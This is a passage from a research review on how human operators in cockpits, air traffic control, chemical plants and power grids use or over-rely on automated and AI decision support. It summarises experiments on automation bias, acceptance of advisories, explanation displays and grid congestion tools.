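| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed all three phases without a navigation error. The others could generally still work the equipment but failed to keep track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next.

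Casner and colleagues also switched off the system that announces instrument failures and introduced three faults. Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault and said so, but many did not follow it up. When one altimeter was faulty, 11 of the 16 compared it with the others, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When a blockage made all the airspeed readings wrong, as happened before Air France flight 447 crashed, 15 of the 16 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. After the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half set off the warning four or more times. Pilots who reported practising with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest, possibly because that practice covered only a few familiar failures.

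An experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about roughly every two minutes. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the flight management computer was available, compared with 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they follow what the computer is doing and lose them otherwise.

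That explanation fits the data, but the sample is small. With 16 pilots, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. Less careful pilots may also both daydream more and navigate worse. The experiment did not test the same pilots earlier or include a comparison group without automation, so it shows which skills were weak but not how much they had declined. An older experiment makes real decay more likely. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them after four months without flying. As Casner and colleagues recount, the pilots' hand skills held up well, but skills such as recalling procedures and visualising the aircraft's position had deteriorated significantly.

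Grid operators, dispatchers and controllers have few manual skills to preserve. Most of their work is tracking the state of the system, remembering the next step and spotting readings that do not fit, the abilities that were weakest in these pilots. If the same pattern holds in control rooms, an operator may still know every switching command but struggle to work out which one to use.

### When a person and an AI do better together

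An organisation deciding whether to keep a human check needs to know whether the person and the software together outperform the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call this human-AI synergy and distinguish it from human augmentation, in which the combination outperforms the person alone. A combination can achieve augmentation and still perform worse than the software would without the person.

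"When combinations of humans and AI are useful" (2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed signs of a gain.

The result depended strongly on who was better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Two of the experiments illustrate the difference:

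| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying species of bird | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who know birds well can probably also tell when the AI has misidentified one. But those who do barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little basis for deciding when to overrule the software. In terms of the earlier model, they catch few of its mistakes and overturn many of its correct answers. This pattern comes from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the tasks may account for part of it.

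Skitka's students scored about 84 alone and just under 89 with the aid, which would have scored 88 by itself. The combination did better than either alone, but its gain over the aid was tiny given that the students had perfectly accurate gauges to consult.

Average accuracy also leaves out much that matters in a control room. Most of these experiments counted right and wrong answers without weighing how serious each error would be, so a person who lowered average accuracy but prevented the one disastrous mistake would count as a failure. Software that outperforms operators on ordinary days may also do worse than they do in a storm. If operators can recognise such unusual cases, they could judge them better than the software, even if they are less accurate overall.

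Vaccaro and colleagues collected experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few involved advice from a large language model. If the pattern holds for newer systems, human checks will reduce accuracy more often as software improves, which the model of overrides also implies.

### Remedies

Skitka tested three obvious remedies with 144 students on a shorter version of the same task: adding a second person, telling people to check, and reminding them as they worked. Forty-eight students worked alone and the rest in pairs, one as pilot and the other as co-pilot. Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must, and taught a third about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

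None of these measures, including adding a second crew member, reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six (31%). If two people each missed 31% of unannounced events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. But the co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, and each person may have relied on the other or on the aid. Real co-pilots and shift supervisors also have other work, so having a second person on duty may add less protection than expected.

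Teaching students about the errors reduced errors of commission. Students taught this way followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training and 3.31 for those told that they must verify. Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt had any effect. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude more pessimistically that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with the students' results, since even those who had learned about the problem followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

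Evidence is mixed on whether making people accountable for their decisions helps. Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were for their performance and found no significant effect. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. That comparison was made after the fact, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. An employer therefore cannot count on operators checking more or making fewer errors because they are formally responsible for every approval.

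In the complacency experiments, people monitored automation better when its reliability changed, which suggests another remedy. Instead of making grid software less reliable, a supervisor could insert test failures that don't affect the real system. Operators would then have a reason to keep monitoring, and their employer would learn how many test failures they catch. But if tests were too frequent, operators could learn to treat a real failure as another exercise.

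An operator could also record a decision before seeing the advice. This would preserve the active role in planning that Endsley and Kiris thought automation took away, and the record would show whether the advice changed good decisions or bad ones. None of the experiments described here tested this method, and it would take more time because the operator would have to test two remedies instead of one. It might be better to reserve it for decisions with a deadline hours away, or for a sample of routine ones.

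Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots practice the thinking tasks more often, and suggest that cheap computer simulators might be enough for this. They also propose that pilots follow the automation more actively, but question whether people can be trained to keep paying attention to a system that rarely fails.

### Students, short sessions and rare failures

Operators differ from these participants in ways that could make them better or worse at catching mistakes. Students have had minutes of practice and lose nothing by being wrong, while trained operators know the system, can recognise an implausible reading and are responsible for the result. These differences should help operators catch more mistakes than Skitka's students did. Experienced pilots still made errors, so training does not eliminate the problem. The experiments do not show how much it helps, because nobody gave students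 and pilots the same task and compared their error rates.

Frequent failures probably bias the experiments the other way. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in 67 minutes, and the students knew that it would sometimes be wrong. Suppose a control room receives 10,000 advisories a year and a dangerously wrong one every three years. Its operators would see one such failure in 30,000 advisories, compared with 12 in 100 for the students. If 20 minutes of steady behaviour reduces checking, three years of it may reduce checking further, but experiments this short cannot show by how much.

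Checking was also unusually easy in Skitka's experiment, since the right answer was always on the screen. A grid operator may need to run a simulation to find it, and an emergency manager deciding about a hurricane cannot find it until the storm arrives. But the students had to keep a joystick on target throughout, while an operator can often stop other work to look into a strange recommendation.

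The 41% of unannounced events that students missed is therefore not a reliable estimate for a control room. The experiments are more useful for comparing conditions, such as constant and changing reliability, or training with and without a warning about bias. Even these comparisons need testing on professionals, because a measure that doesn't help students might help people who have spent years learning what to check.

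Researchers use frequent failures because they need enough of them to estimate how often people miss one. A truly unexpected failure gives only one observation per person, since everyone expects the next. If 20 operators each faced a single surprise and eight missed it, the estimated miss rate would be 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%. Professionals are also expensive and hard to take off shift, so researchers who study them usually have to choose between realistic surprise and precise estimates.

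## Simulator trials with air traffic controllers

Researchers usually test advisories on one part of an air traffic controller's job: spotting that two aircraft will pass too close together and choosing a manoeuvre to keep them apart. If the controller fails to keep them apart, cockpit equipment tells the pilots to climb or descend.

Suppose two aircraft at the same level are flying at 450 knots on perpendicular tracks and will both reach the crossing point in eight minutes. If the controller immediately turns one of them 10 degrees to pass behind the other, they will miss each other by about 7.4 nautical miles, which is above the usual minimum of 5. If the controller waits four minutes, the same turn leaves only 3.7 nautical miles, and keeping the minimum separation takes a turn of about 14 degrees. The controller could also turn the other aircraft, turn both by less, or move one to another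 level. Several of these options are safe, so a controller may dislike an advisory even when it is sound.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) asked whether controllers prefer advisories that resemble their own solutions. Strategic conformance is the match between how the software appears to solve a problem and how the individual operator would solve it. The first trial was part of MUFASA, a European research project on air traffic automation.

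Sixteen experienced controllers first solved conflicts by hand, each meeting the same conflict four times without knowing it. In a later session, software appeared to recommend solutions to that conflict, but controllers had produced them all. Half were replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and half were a colleague's, which were safe but different.

Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and responded to them faster. But they still rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (23.8%), according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's page on the follow-up project.

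In the model of overrides, these rejections count as overriding right advice, which operators did 5% of the time in the earlier example. At 24%, with the other figures unchanged, a human check would help only if the software were wrong more than about 9% of the time, instead of 2%. But one override in five ended badly in that example, which is surely too pessimistic for a professional with minutes to separate two aircraft. If only one in 100 ended badly, the threshold would fall to about 0.4%. Rejecting safe advice therefore does little harm when the controller has time to find another answer, but much more when there is no time.

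In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine in training, to find out why controllers had rejected automated advice. They considered three possible causes: controllers might be inconsistent from one day to the next, biased against advice from a machine, or unable to see from the display why the advice made sense.

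To test consistency, the researchers had all 14 controllers solve the same right-angle conflict four times. They classified the solutions in four ways, and ten controllers did the same thing every time by at least one of these classifications. But only three consistently turned one particular aircraft to the right. Eleven made the same choice at least three times out of four about whether the aircraft they turned should pass in front of the other or behind it, but about nine would be expected to do so by chance, which weakens this as evidence of consistency. After analysing the data from all the trials, Westin concluded that controllers repeat their general strategy but vary details such as the direction and size of the turn. A replay could therefore show a controller a turn they would not have chosen that day.

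To test for bias, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some advisories came from another controller and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, which left almost no room for acceptance to differ between the two sources. Two people said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, and one said there had been no reason to distrust the advice. In a questionnaire, controllers rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same whichever source the researchers named.

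The nine trainees tested two versions of the display. One showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed this for all its possible speeds at once. Trainees found the fuller version more cluttered but easier to understand, and accepted advisories equally often with both. They accepted 14 of 18 advisories based on their own style and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. None of the three explanations is proven, but inconsistency fits the results best.

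### Personal, group and optimised advice

A later European project, MAHALO, tried to replace the replays with machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom they could analyse. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. The team planned to train a neural network on each person's choices. Its input was a picture of the safe and unsafe manoeuvres, and its output was the aircraft to turn and a range of heading changes, such as 11 to 15 degrees to the right.

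Thirty-six conflicts were too few for a network to learn one person's habits reliably, so the researchers built the personal advisories from patterns they found in each controller's solutions. Because most controllers varied their choice of aircraft, direction and distance, these advisories matched some people poorly. A group model trained on the pooled solutions worked adequately, with 720 examples for the Italian trial and 1,296 for the Swedish one. The advice the researchers called "optimal" came from a third model, which learned by trial and error, rather than from the controllers' choices, to keep aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

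Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised a software agent that did the routine work, detected conflicts and recommended a heading. It presented the advice at three levels of transparency: a line showing the new heading, the line with a diagram of safe and unsafe manoeuvres, or the line and diagram with a written explanation that included the intended separation. Controllers could accept the heading, adjust it or change the aircraft's flight level instead. Only the Swedish controllers could reject an advisory. Each controller saw each of two conflicts nine times, once for every combination of model and transparency level.

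| Trial and angle between the aircraft | Which advice controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Optimised, over personal and group |
| Italy, 134 degrees | No overall winner; it varied with transparency |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Personal and group, over optimised |

Personal advice therefore did not consistently do better. A likely reason is that the optimised model behaved differently in the two countries. In Italy it gave advice early, with a target separation of about 7 nautical miles. In Sweden it gave advice later, with a target of about 10.5 nautical miles, more than twice the minimum, and controllers often adjusted the heading to bring the aircraft closer together. In several comparisons, controllers whose usual margin was near the optimised model's target responded more favourably to its advice.

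Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but their results better support the narrower claim that controllers want advice with a margin close to their own. They suggest letting each controller adjust the margin while the software optimises the rest, which would need far less data than modelling each person.

Transparency had no significant overall effect, and where it seemed to matter, more information tended to make controllers less favourable towards the advice. Westin and colleagues think this happened because the text and diagram showed the intended separation, so controllers could see that it differed from the one they wanted. They argue that transparency should help a controller judge whether advice suits the situation, even if the controller then rejects it.

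The effects on performance were small. The type of advice had a significant effect on workload in only one of the four cases, and on response time in one, where controllers reacted faster to personal than to group advice. The trial did not test whether advisories helped controllers keep aircraft apart. Controllers also handled only one conflict at a time, and had already solved the same two conflicts repeatedly by hand.

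### When controllers want an explanation

Another European project, ARTIMATION, tested explanations more directly. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate solutions and keeps mostly the best. They showed its advice to 21 people. The methods section lists 11 experts and 10 students, but the abstract reverses these numbers. Most of the experts were instructors, and the rest were former controllers.

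Participants watched a 45-second video of the traffic, studied the advice for up to a minute and drew the solution they would use. The "black box" version of the advice showed only the recommended routes and instructions. A heat map version also showed the areas the algorithm had found safe or dangerous. A storyboard version showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller delayed.

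All 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because they could decide faster with it. Students liked the look of the heat map, and some valued the freedom to find their own solution in it, but six of the ten chose the black box for future use. Most participants saw little use for advice on conflicts between two aircraft. They thought advice could help with three or more, but expected that the explanations would then take too long to read.

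Students trusted the advice more than experts did. They were also the group that most often said a mismatch made them doubt their own solution, while experts tended to assume their own was better. Such doubt is useful if the software is right but dangerous if it is wrong. Hurter and colleagues measured agreement and opinions, so their results do not show whether the students' doubts led to better decisions.

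In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight licensed air traffic control officers (ATCOs) that question. They described to the controllers a busy sector in which an AI recommends turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude, then went through 11 reasons for wanting an explanation.

All eight controllers wanted an explanation when writing a report afterwards, and seven wanted one when explaining a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the AI, and six to understand why it treated two similar conflicts differently. Only half clearly wanted one when they disagreed with the advice, and seven saw no need for one when they agreed. The controllers were answering about an imagined situation and might behave differently with real traffic. But their answers fit the ARTIMATION results, since most of the uses they favoured come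 when nobody is waiting for an instruction.

One practical option is to show only the advice during live traffic, with a "Why?" button, as one controller proposed, and keep the full explanation for training and review. This works less well when the controller and the software make the same mistake, because a controller who agrees with the advice sees no reason to press the button and misses whatever the explanation might have revealed. A separate check that runs automatically, such as an independent conflict alert, would be more useful in that case.

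### Whether acceptance is a good outcome

Most of these trials reasonably count acceptance as a success, because advice has no effect if controllers ignore it. But an advisory that copies the controller's own solution does not change the decision. In the MUFASA follow-up, Westin and colleagues acknowledge that matching the controller's solution does not show whether a decision is good and will sometimes reproduce human errors.

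Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a controller handles 100 conflicts using software that imitates them perfectly, and accepts 95 of its advisories. None of the 95 improves on what the controller would have done anyway. An optimiser finds a better solution than the controller's in 20 of the conflicts and a worse one in five. If the controller accepts 60% of its advice without being able to tell good from bad, 12 decisions get better and three get worse. The optimiser does more good despite its lower acceptance rate. The benefit would be greater if the controller could recognise the five bad advisories, but none of the trials above measured that ability. In the MUFASA follow-up, the researchers even told participants that every advisory would solve the conflict.

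Imitating a controller's decisions may still save time, and a model of the controller's usual approach could detect when a tired controller departs from it. Imitation may also make software easier to introduce, since controllers may not use a tool until they trust it, which they can only learn to do by using it. Westin and colleagues propose starting with advice that matches the controller's style and gradually moving towards better solutions.

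The danger in this plan is that controllers would learn to trust the software while its advice matched what they already thought, and would then extend that trust to different advice they had never tested. Westin warns that personalised systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform. The plan would be safer if controllers knew when the software had stopped imitating them.

Software could also balance a controller's habits against efficiency from the start. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes an experiment by Guleria and colleagues that compared advice matching the controller's habits, advice minimising travel time, and advice balancing the two. Controllers liked the matching advice best, followed closely by the balanced advice, and liked the purely efficient advice least. If that result holds, designers could gain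 some efficiency with little loss of acceptance. However, a personalised solution might be harder for the next controller to understand at a handover, which is a reason to prefer common methods even where individual ones are more popular.

### Examining software like a trainee controller

Judging the quality of advice requires a standard other than whether the controller likes it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) based their standard, which they call Machine Basic Training, on the five-month basic course at NATS, the main British air traffic control provider. The software controlled the simulated traffic by itself, and the people in the loop were examiners.

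The researchers tested two prototypes. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts and from training materials. Falcon searches for efficient routes that meet its safety requirements. Each controlled traffic in three 30-minute exam exercises that its developers had not used for training. Instructors watched and wrote reports on four of the course's six competencies, leaving out communication and human factors. A certified assessor then used the reports to grade each competency as satisfactory (a pass in the table) or unsatisfactory (a fail).

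| Agent and date of test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Neither agent passed overall, because a candidate must pass in every competency. Falcon never let two aircraft get closer than the minimum separation, and the assessor wrote that Hawk maintained separation throughout, so counting only losses of separation would have given both a perfect score.

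The assessor failed them because trainees must ensure separation as well as maintain it, which means their instructions must keep aircraft apart even if they give no further ones. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the level of another. A controller could clear it all the way up and plan to turn it before the two meet, but a slow reply from the pilot could then cause a conflict. The safer method is to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed. If the pilot replies promptly, both methods get the same score.

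The developers also used the written reports to find faults that a score would not have explained. In the first round, Hawk handled conflicts with short-term plans and seemed not to account for the wider traffic situation. The developers changed it to identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and the assessor passed its planning seven months later.

Expert graders agreed only moderately. In a test of the grading, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by software. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.59, and they were about as consistent on software as on people. Part of the standard also rewards software for working the way people do. Falcon lost marks for controlling partly because its highly optimised routes did not look like the orderly techniques instructors teach. This may be fair if a person has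 to take over its traffic, but it could also penalise a good solution for being unfamiliar.

Faults that cause no visible trouble may be the hardest for a controller supervising such software to catch. In one set of three exercises totalling 90 minutes, the assessor's summary listed one unsafe clearance by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation, or about one fault every 13 minutes. The instructors who noticed these faults were there only to look for them. Carvell and colleagues did not test how many faults a controller would catch while also running the sector.

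## Simulator trials in power, process-plant and railway control rooms

The trials with air traffic controllers mostly concerned a single choice of manoeuvre to keep two aircraft apart. Operators of chemical plants and power grids often have to work out what has failed before they can choose a remedy, and the remedy may take several steps. Decision support can help with more of this work, but the operator also has more to check.

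### AI suggestions in a simulated chemical plant

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested an AI recommender in a simulated control room for a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The participants were 47 chemical engineering graduate students. All had an alarm list and step-by-step procedures on screen, and about half also had a box of AI suggestions. (The paper gives group sizes of 23 and 25, which add up to 48.) The box was the only difference between the displays, so the comparison shows what AI advice adds to on-screen procedures.

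The recommender starts with a dynamic influence diagram, a model that engineers build from expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations. It estimates how likely each possible fault is, given the current readings, and scores each action by its expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum over all possible faults of (value of the action if that fault is present × probability of that fault)

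Suppose the pressure in the methanol tank is falling, with an 80% chance that the automatic pressure controller has failed and a 20% chance that the nitrogen supply has. Adjusting the nitrogen valve by hand is worth 100 points if the controller has failed and nothing if the supply has, so it scores 80. Switching to the backup supply is worth 40 and 100 points respectively, so it scores 52, and the software recommends the valve. If a new reading raises the chance of a supply failure to 60%, the scores become 40 and 76, and the advice changes. (These numbers are invented.)

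The diagram can give a valve setting only as a range. To get an exact number, the recommender uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. It has a separate program for each fault. If the number falls outside the diagram's range, the screen shows only the range. This is a useful safeguard against a bad number, but not against a wrong diagnosis, which would also lead to the wrong procedure and range.

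The box could show the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded, and it blinked when the advice changed. The students acknowledged each suggestion and then made the change themselves, so a human was in the loop throughout. They faced three failures, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes.

| Measure | Students with AI suggestions, compared with those without |
|---|---|
| Time to react and to recover | Shorter |
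| Match with the settings in the operating manual | Closer |
| Number of alarms | Lower |
| Self-rated workload | Lower |
| Situation awareness scores | Lower |
| Final outcome for the plant | Nearly the same |

Abbas and colleagues plot these results as group averages on a common scale but do not give the size of each difference. They also describe an earlier experiment in which Hsieh and colleagues (2012) gave 32 graduate students software for identifying the right procedure in a nuclear plant. Errors and decision time both fell by 25%.

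### Whether the students understood less

Abbas and colleagues say in their abstract and conclusion that situation awareness rose with AI, but in their results and discussion they say it was lower. The detailed comparison supports the second claim, and they warn that better performance may come with reduced awareness and over-reliance on the system.

The lower scores have more than one possible explanation. One of the two awareness questionnaires asks about arousal and concentration as well as understanding, so students who found the task easier might score lower even if they understood the plant equally well. Eye tracking showed that students with AI looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures, and made smaller and slower eye movements. This could mean that they stopped following the rest of the plant or that they knew where to look.

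The experiment also could not measure over-reliance directly, because the researchers treated all the AI's advice as optimal. In the model of overrides, it could show how often people reject right advice, but not how often they spot wrong advice. Students who departed further from the recommended settings took longer to recover the plant, as expected when the advice is good. Skitka could measure over-reliance because some of the aid's instructions were wrong.

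The suggestions helped less in the hardest scenario, in which a second critical alarm set off a flood of others. Students with AI were less accurate and had a higher workload than in the earlier failures. The recommended cooling setting kept changing abruptly, and they had to copy it by hand while other alarms sounded. Abbas and colleagues suggest either letting the software act by itself in such cases or leaving control to the operator.

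An intermediate arrangement might work better, in which the operator approves a strategy and a safe range and the software makes adjustments within that range. Copying numbers takes up the operator's time without using their judgement. In Kaber and Endsley's experiments, help with carrying out actions worked best until the automation failed, so this arrangement would need to be tested with automation failures.

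Abbas and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict which students would lose control of the plant, using alarms, plant readings and the students' actions. They report 95.8% accuracy in the alarm flood. However, they identified which of the model's states meant "failure" by comparing its output with the known results, and left testing live predictions to future work. They propose that software could use such a prediction to offer to take over, subject to the operator's approval. Fitts and colleagues similarly suggested that machines should monitor people. But the request for approval would arrive when the operator was already overloaded.

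### Advice that people did not use

The plant experiment was part of a wider study of 92 people, which Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*. Besides the two groups above, the study included two groups with paper procedures, only one of which had alarms colour-coded by priority. On average, people with paper procedures and colour-coded alarms rated the support from their procedures slightly higher than the other groups did, including the group with AI.

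The researchers' notes on how people behaved help explain this. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many people who had the AI preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when short of time. Others tried to follow both, became confused when the two seemed to conflict, and then stopped using the AI. Several did not notice a suggestion straight away, and some skipped crucial steps in the ones they followed.

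Falling back on the AI when time is short is risky, because that is when an operator is least able to check it. It would be safer to combine both sets of instructions in one procedure, with the AI marking the current step and filling in the setting, so that the operator would not have to compare them during an emergency.

Participants ignored human instructions as well as the software. In the alarm flood, a supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none did so exclusively. One participant, trying to close a window, pressed the emergency shutdown button, which was the same blue as the close button. A recommender would not have prevented either problem, but better alarm handling might have helped with the first and a different button colour with the second.

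### A power-grid expert and an early recommender

In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested ACAT, a program that uses a neural network to recommend actions that would keep a power grid within its limits if a line or transformer failed. They trained one pilot participant, an expert, on an unfamiliar test grid and its operating manual. He worked through seven scenarios with and without ACAT in a replica of a utility control room. He could try a solution on a study copy of the grid before applying it on the console that represented the real grid.

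The expert avoided using the advice in many of the scenarios where he had it. He said that interpreting it took longer than solving the problem without it. In four of the seven scenarios he took between 19% and 96% longer with ACAT than on his first attempt without it. He was faster in the other three, but in one of those he had remembered the solution.

Practice probably affected his times more than the software did. When he repeated three scenarios without ACAT, he needed about 32% to 41% of his original time. One person's results are too few to separate these effects reliably, and the researchers' analysis found no significant effect of ACAT on completion time.

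The quality of the solutions was also mixed. The researchers scored how much he changed the grid, since moving generation costs money and switching equipment carries some risk. With ACAT he made larger changes in four scenarios, smaller ones in two, and almost the same in the seventh. In a medium-difficulty scenario with an overload, his score fell from 369 on the first attempt without advice to 182 with it. The researchers treat this as a case where ACAT helped, but his score also fell to 285 when he repeated the scenario without advice, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

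In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than his operating procedures, rating it about one point lower on a five-point scale. These included the overload scenario, even though his solution with ACAT was better there. He explained that he had not used the software long enough to know how reliable it was.

Some of the problems he raised were easy to fix. ACAT identified equipment by bus numbers (labels for connection points in the grid model), but operators know substations by name. He would have had to translate each recommendation before using it, which operators have no time to do in an emergency. He also wanted the software to show information about reactive power, which affects voltage, when it recommended disconnecting customers.

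A more serious objection was that ACAT recommended disconnecting customers too often. He solved every scenario without this last resort. ACAT also did not suggest switching lines or starting idle power stations. Rejecting its advice to disconnect customers was therefore often good judgement, and a better explanation would not have made that advice more acceptable. TenneT's GridOptions tool leaves more room for judgement by offering several remedies, but that helps only if they include the ones operators would use.

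The expert's confidence was not always reliable either. In a scenario with a risk of voltage collapse, he found a complete solution with ACAT on the study copy, but then left out one switching step on the main console because he was confident it was unnecessary, and some equipment remained outside its limits. A final automatic check of the actions taken would catch this kind of mistake whether or not the operator had followed the software.

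### When many companies use AI

These experiments put one person in front of one control system, but on a real grid, one company's decision changes the problem the others face. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) used simulations to study what happens as AI spreads among such companies.

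The players represent power generators, which choose how much electricity to produce, and load aggregators, which choose how much demand to serve. Each player tries to raise its own payoff, and all of them lose if supply and demand do not match. At each step the simulation picks one player to reconsider its decision. That player chooses at random, but favours actions with higher payoffs:

probability of an action = exp(T × its payoff) ÷ sum of exp(T × payoff) over all available actions

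The number T sets how strongly the player favours the best action. If two actions have payoffs of 10 and 8, the player picks the better one about 88% of the time when T is 1 and about 99.8% when T is 3.

Tapia and colleagues let players with AI consider every possible action, while players without it could consider only actions close to their current one. They ran each mix of players 50 times, for 1,000 steps each time. With one AI player of each type, total welfare rose slowly towards its best level. With three of each, it rose faster and stayed fairly stable. With six or more of each, it rose faster still, but more runs then dropped to a much worse level.

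In the working paper, the decline occurs because every player occasionally makes a poor choice, and a player with AI can make a much larger one. Suppose a player without AI can change its output by at most 10 megawatts at a time, while one with AI can change it by 200. Another player can reverse a 10-megawatt mistake in one move, but players limited to 10 megawatts need 20 moves to reverse a 200-megawatt one. The players without AI stabilise the system because their own mistakes are small. RAND's popular summary instead attributes the decline partly to operators without AI, who "struggled to make sense" of the others' unexpected moves, but the working paper's players do not try to interpret each other.

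The decline therefore came from a wide range of actions combined with a chance of choosing badly. Tapia and colleagues also simulated AI that made players decide faster, lose their network connection less often or choose the best action more reliably, and none of these changes caused a similar decline. In the main simulations they changed one ability at a time, so the results do not show what would happen if AI gave players both a wider range of actions and better judgement, as a company would presumably want.

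Limiting the range of actions can also lower welfare. On the paper's scale, where the best possible welfare is around zero, the runs with one or three AI players of each type ended at about −15,000. When every player had a narrow range, welfare settled at about −970,000, still well above the bad outcome of about −4.5 million. A limit on the size of each change might therefore prevent the worst results, but too strict a limit would give up much of the benefit.

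Because no people took part, the simulations cannot show how operators would react to AI-assisted neighbours. A real operator might telephone the other company, notice a pattern in its decisions or ask a regional coordinator to step in. Operators might also misread each other and make things worse. Tapia and colleagues recommend human oversight, but their model has no overseer, so they did not test whether one would help. The model also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, and they could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they built on. A trial with several professionals in linked control rooms, where only some of them had AI, would test the explanation in RAND's summary.

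### Train dispatchers

Neither the plant experiment nor the grid study shows how train dispatchers would use AI advice. AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, has built tools that could help find out. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research site, covers its work up to September 2025. By then the project had added new scenarios to Flatland, a railway simulator, and developed a screen that shows AI recommendations alongside information about the situation. It had also defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures, with protocols for assessing workload, trust and user experience.

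The progress report describes software that performed well against other software, but it gives no results from trials with dispatchers. Swiss dispatchers already use the Rail Control System, but that alone does not show whether it improves their decisions.

A railway trial would have to run for longer than the plant experiment, because a dispatcher's decision can affect traffic for hours. Suppose a rerouting saves four trains five minutes each in the next 15 minutes, but later delays 20 other trains by three minutes each. A 15-minute trial would show a gain of 20 minutes, while the full result would be a loss of 40. Researchers could let the simulator continue after the dispatcher's session ended, then compare the total delay with what the dispatcher and the software would each have caused alone. They would also have to include some wrong advice to see whether dispatchers noticed it.

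## Tests of grid decision-support tools in working control rooms

Few AI tools that recommend actions have moved from the simulator into a working grid control room. GridOptions is one that has. TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, built it to manage congestion. Congestion occurs when the grid cannot safely carry all the power that has to cross it. In the Netherlands, it has raised TenneT's redispatch costs, forced the company to postpone maintenance and led it to refuse new connections in a growing number of regions.

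### How GridOptions searches

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of GridOptions, which covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid, where cheap land has attracted many solar parks. Each evening, operators check whether the next day's forecast flows would overload any equipment, either in normal operation or after a single failure. If so, GridOptions looks for ways to relieve the overload by changing the connections inside nine substations.

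Lines in a substation connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening the coupler splits the substation electrically, which sends power along different routes. This costs far less than redispatch, but grid companies still make little use of it, according to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025). One reason is that there are so many possible arrangements, and the best one may change from hour to hour. GridOptions splits at most three of the nine substations at a time, but if each could split in ten ways, there would still be 87,691 arrangements.

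The software narrows these down in five steps:

1. It estimates the flows for every arrangement and every hour, with and without each possible failure. To save time, it uses a simplified calculation that ignores voltage.
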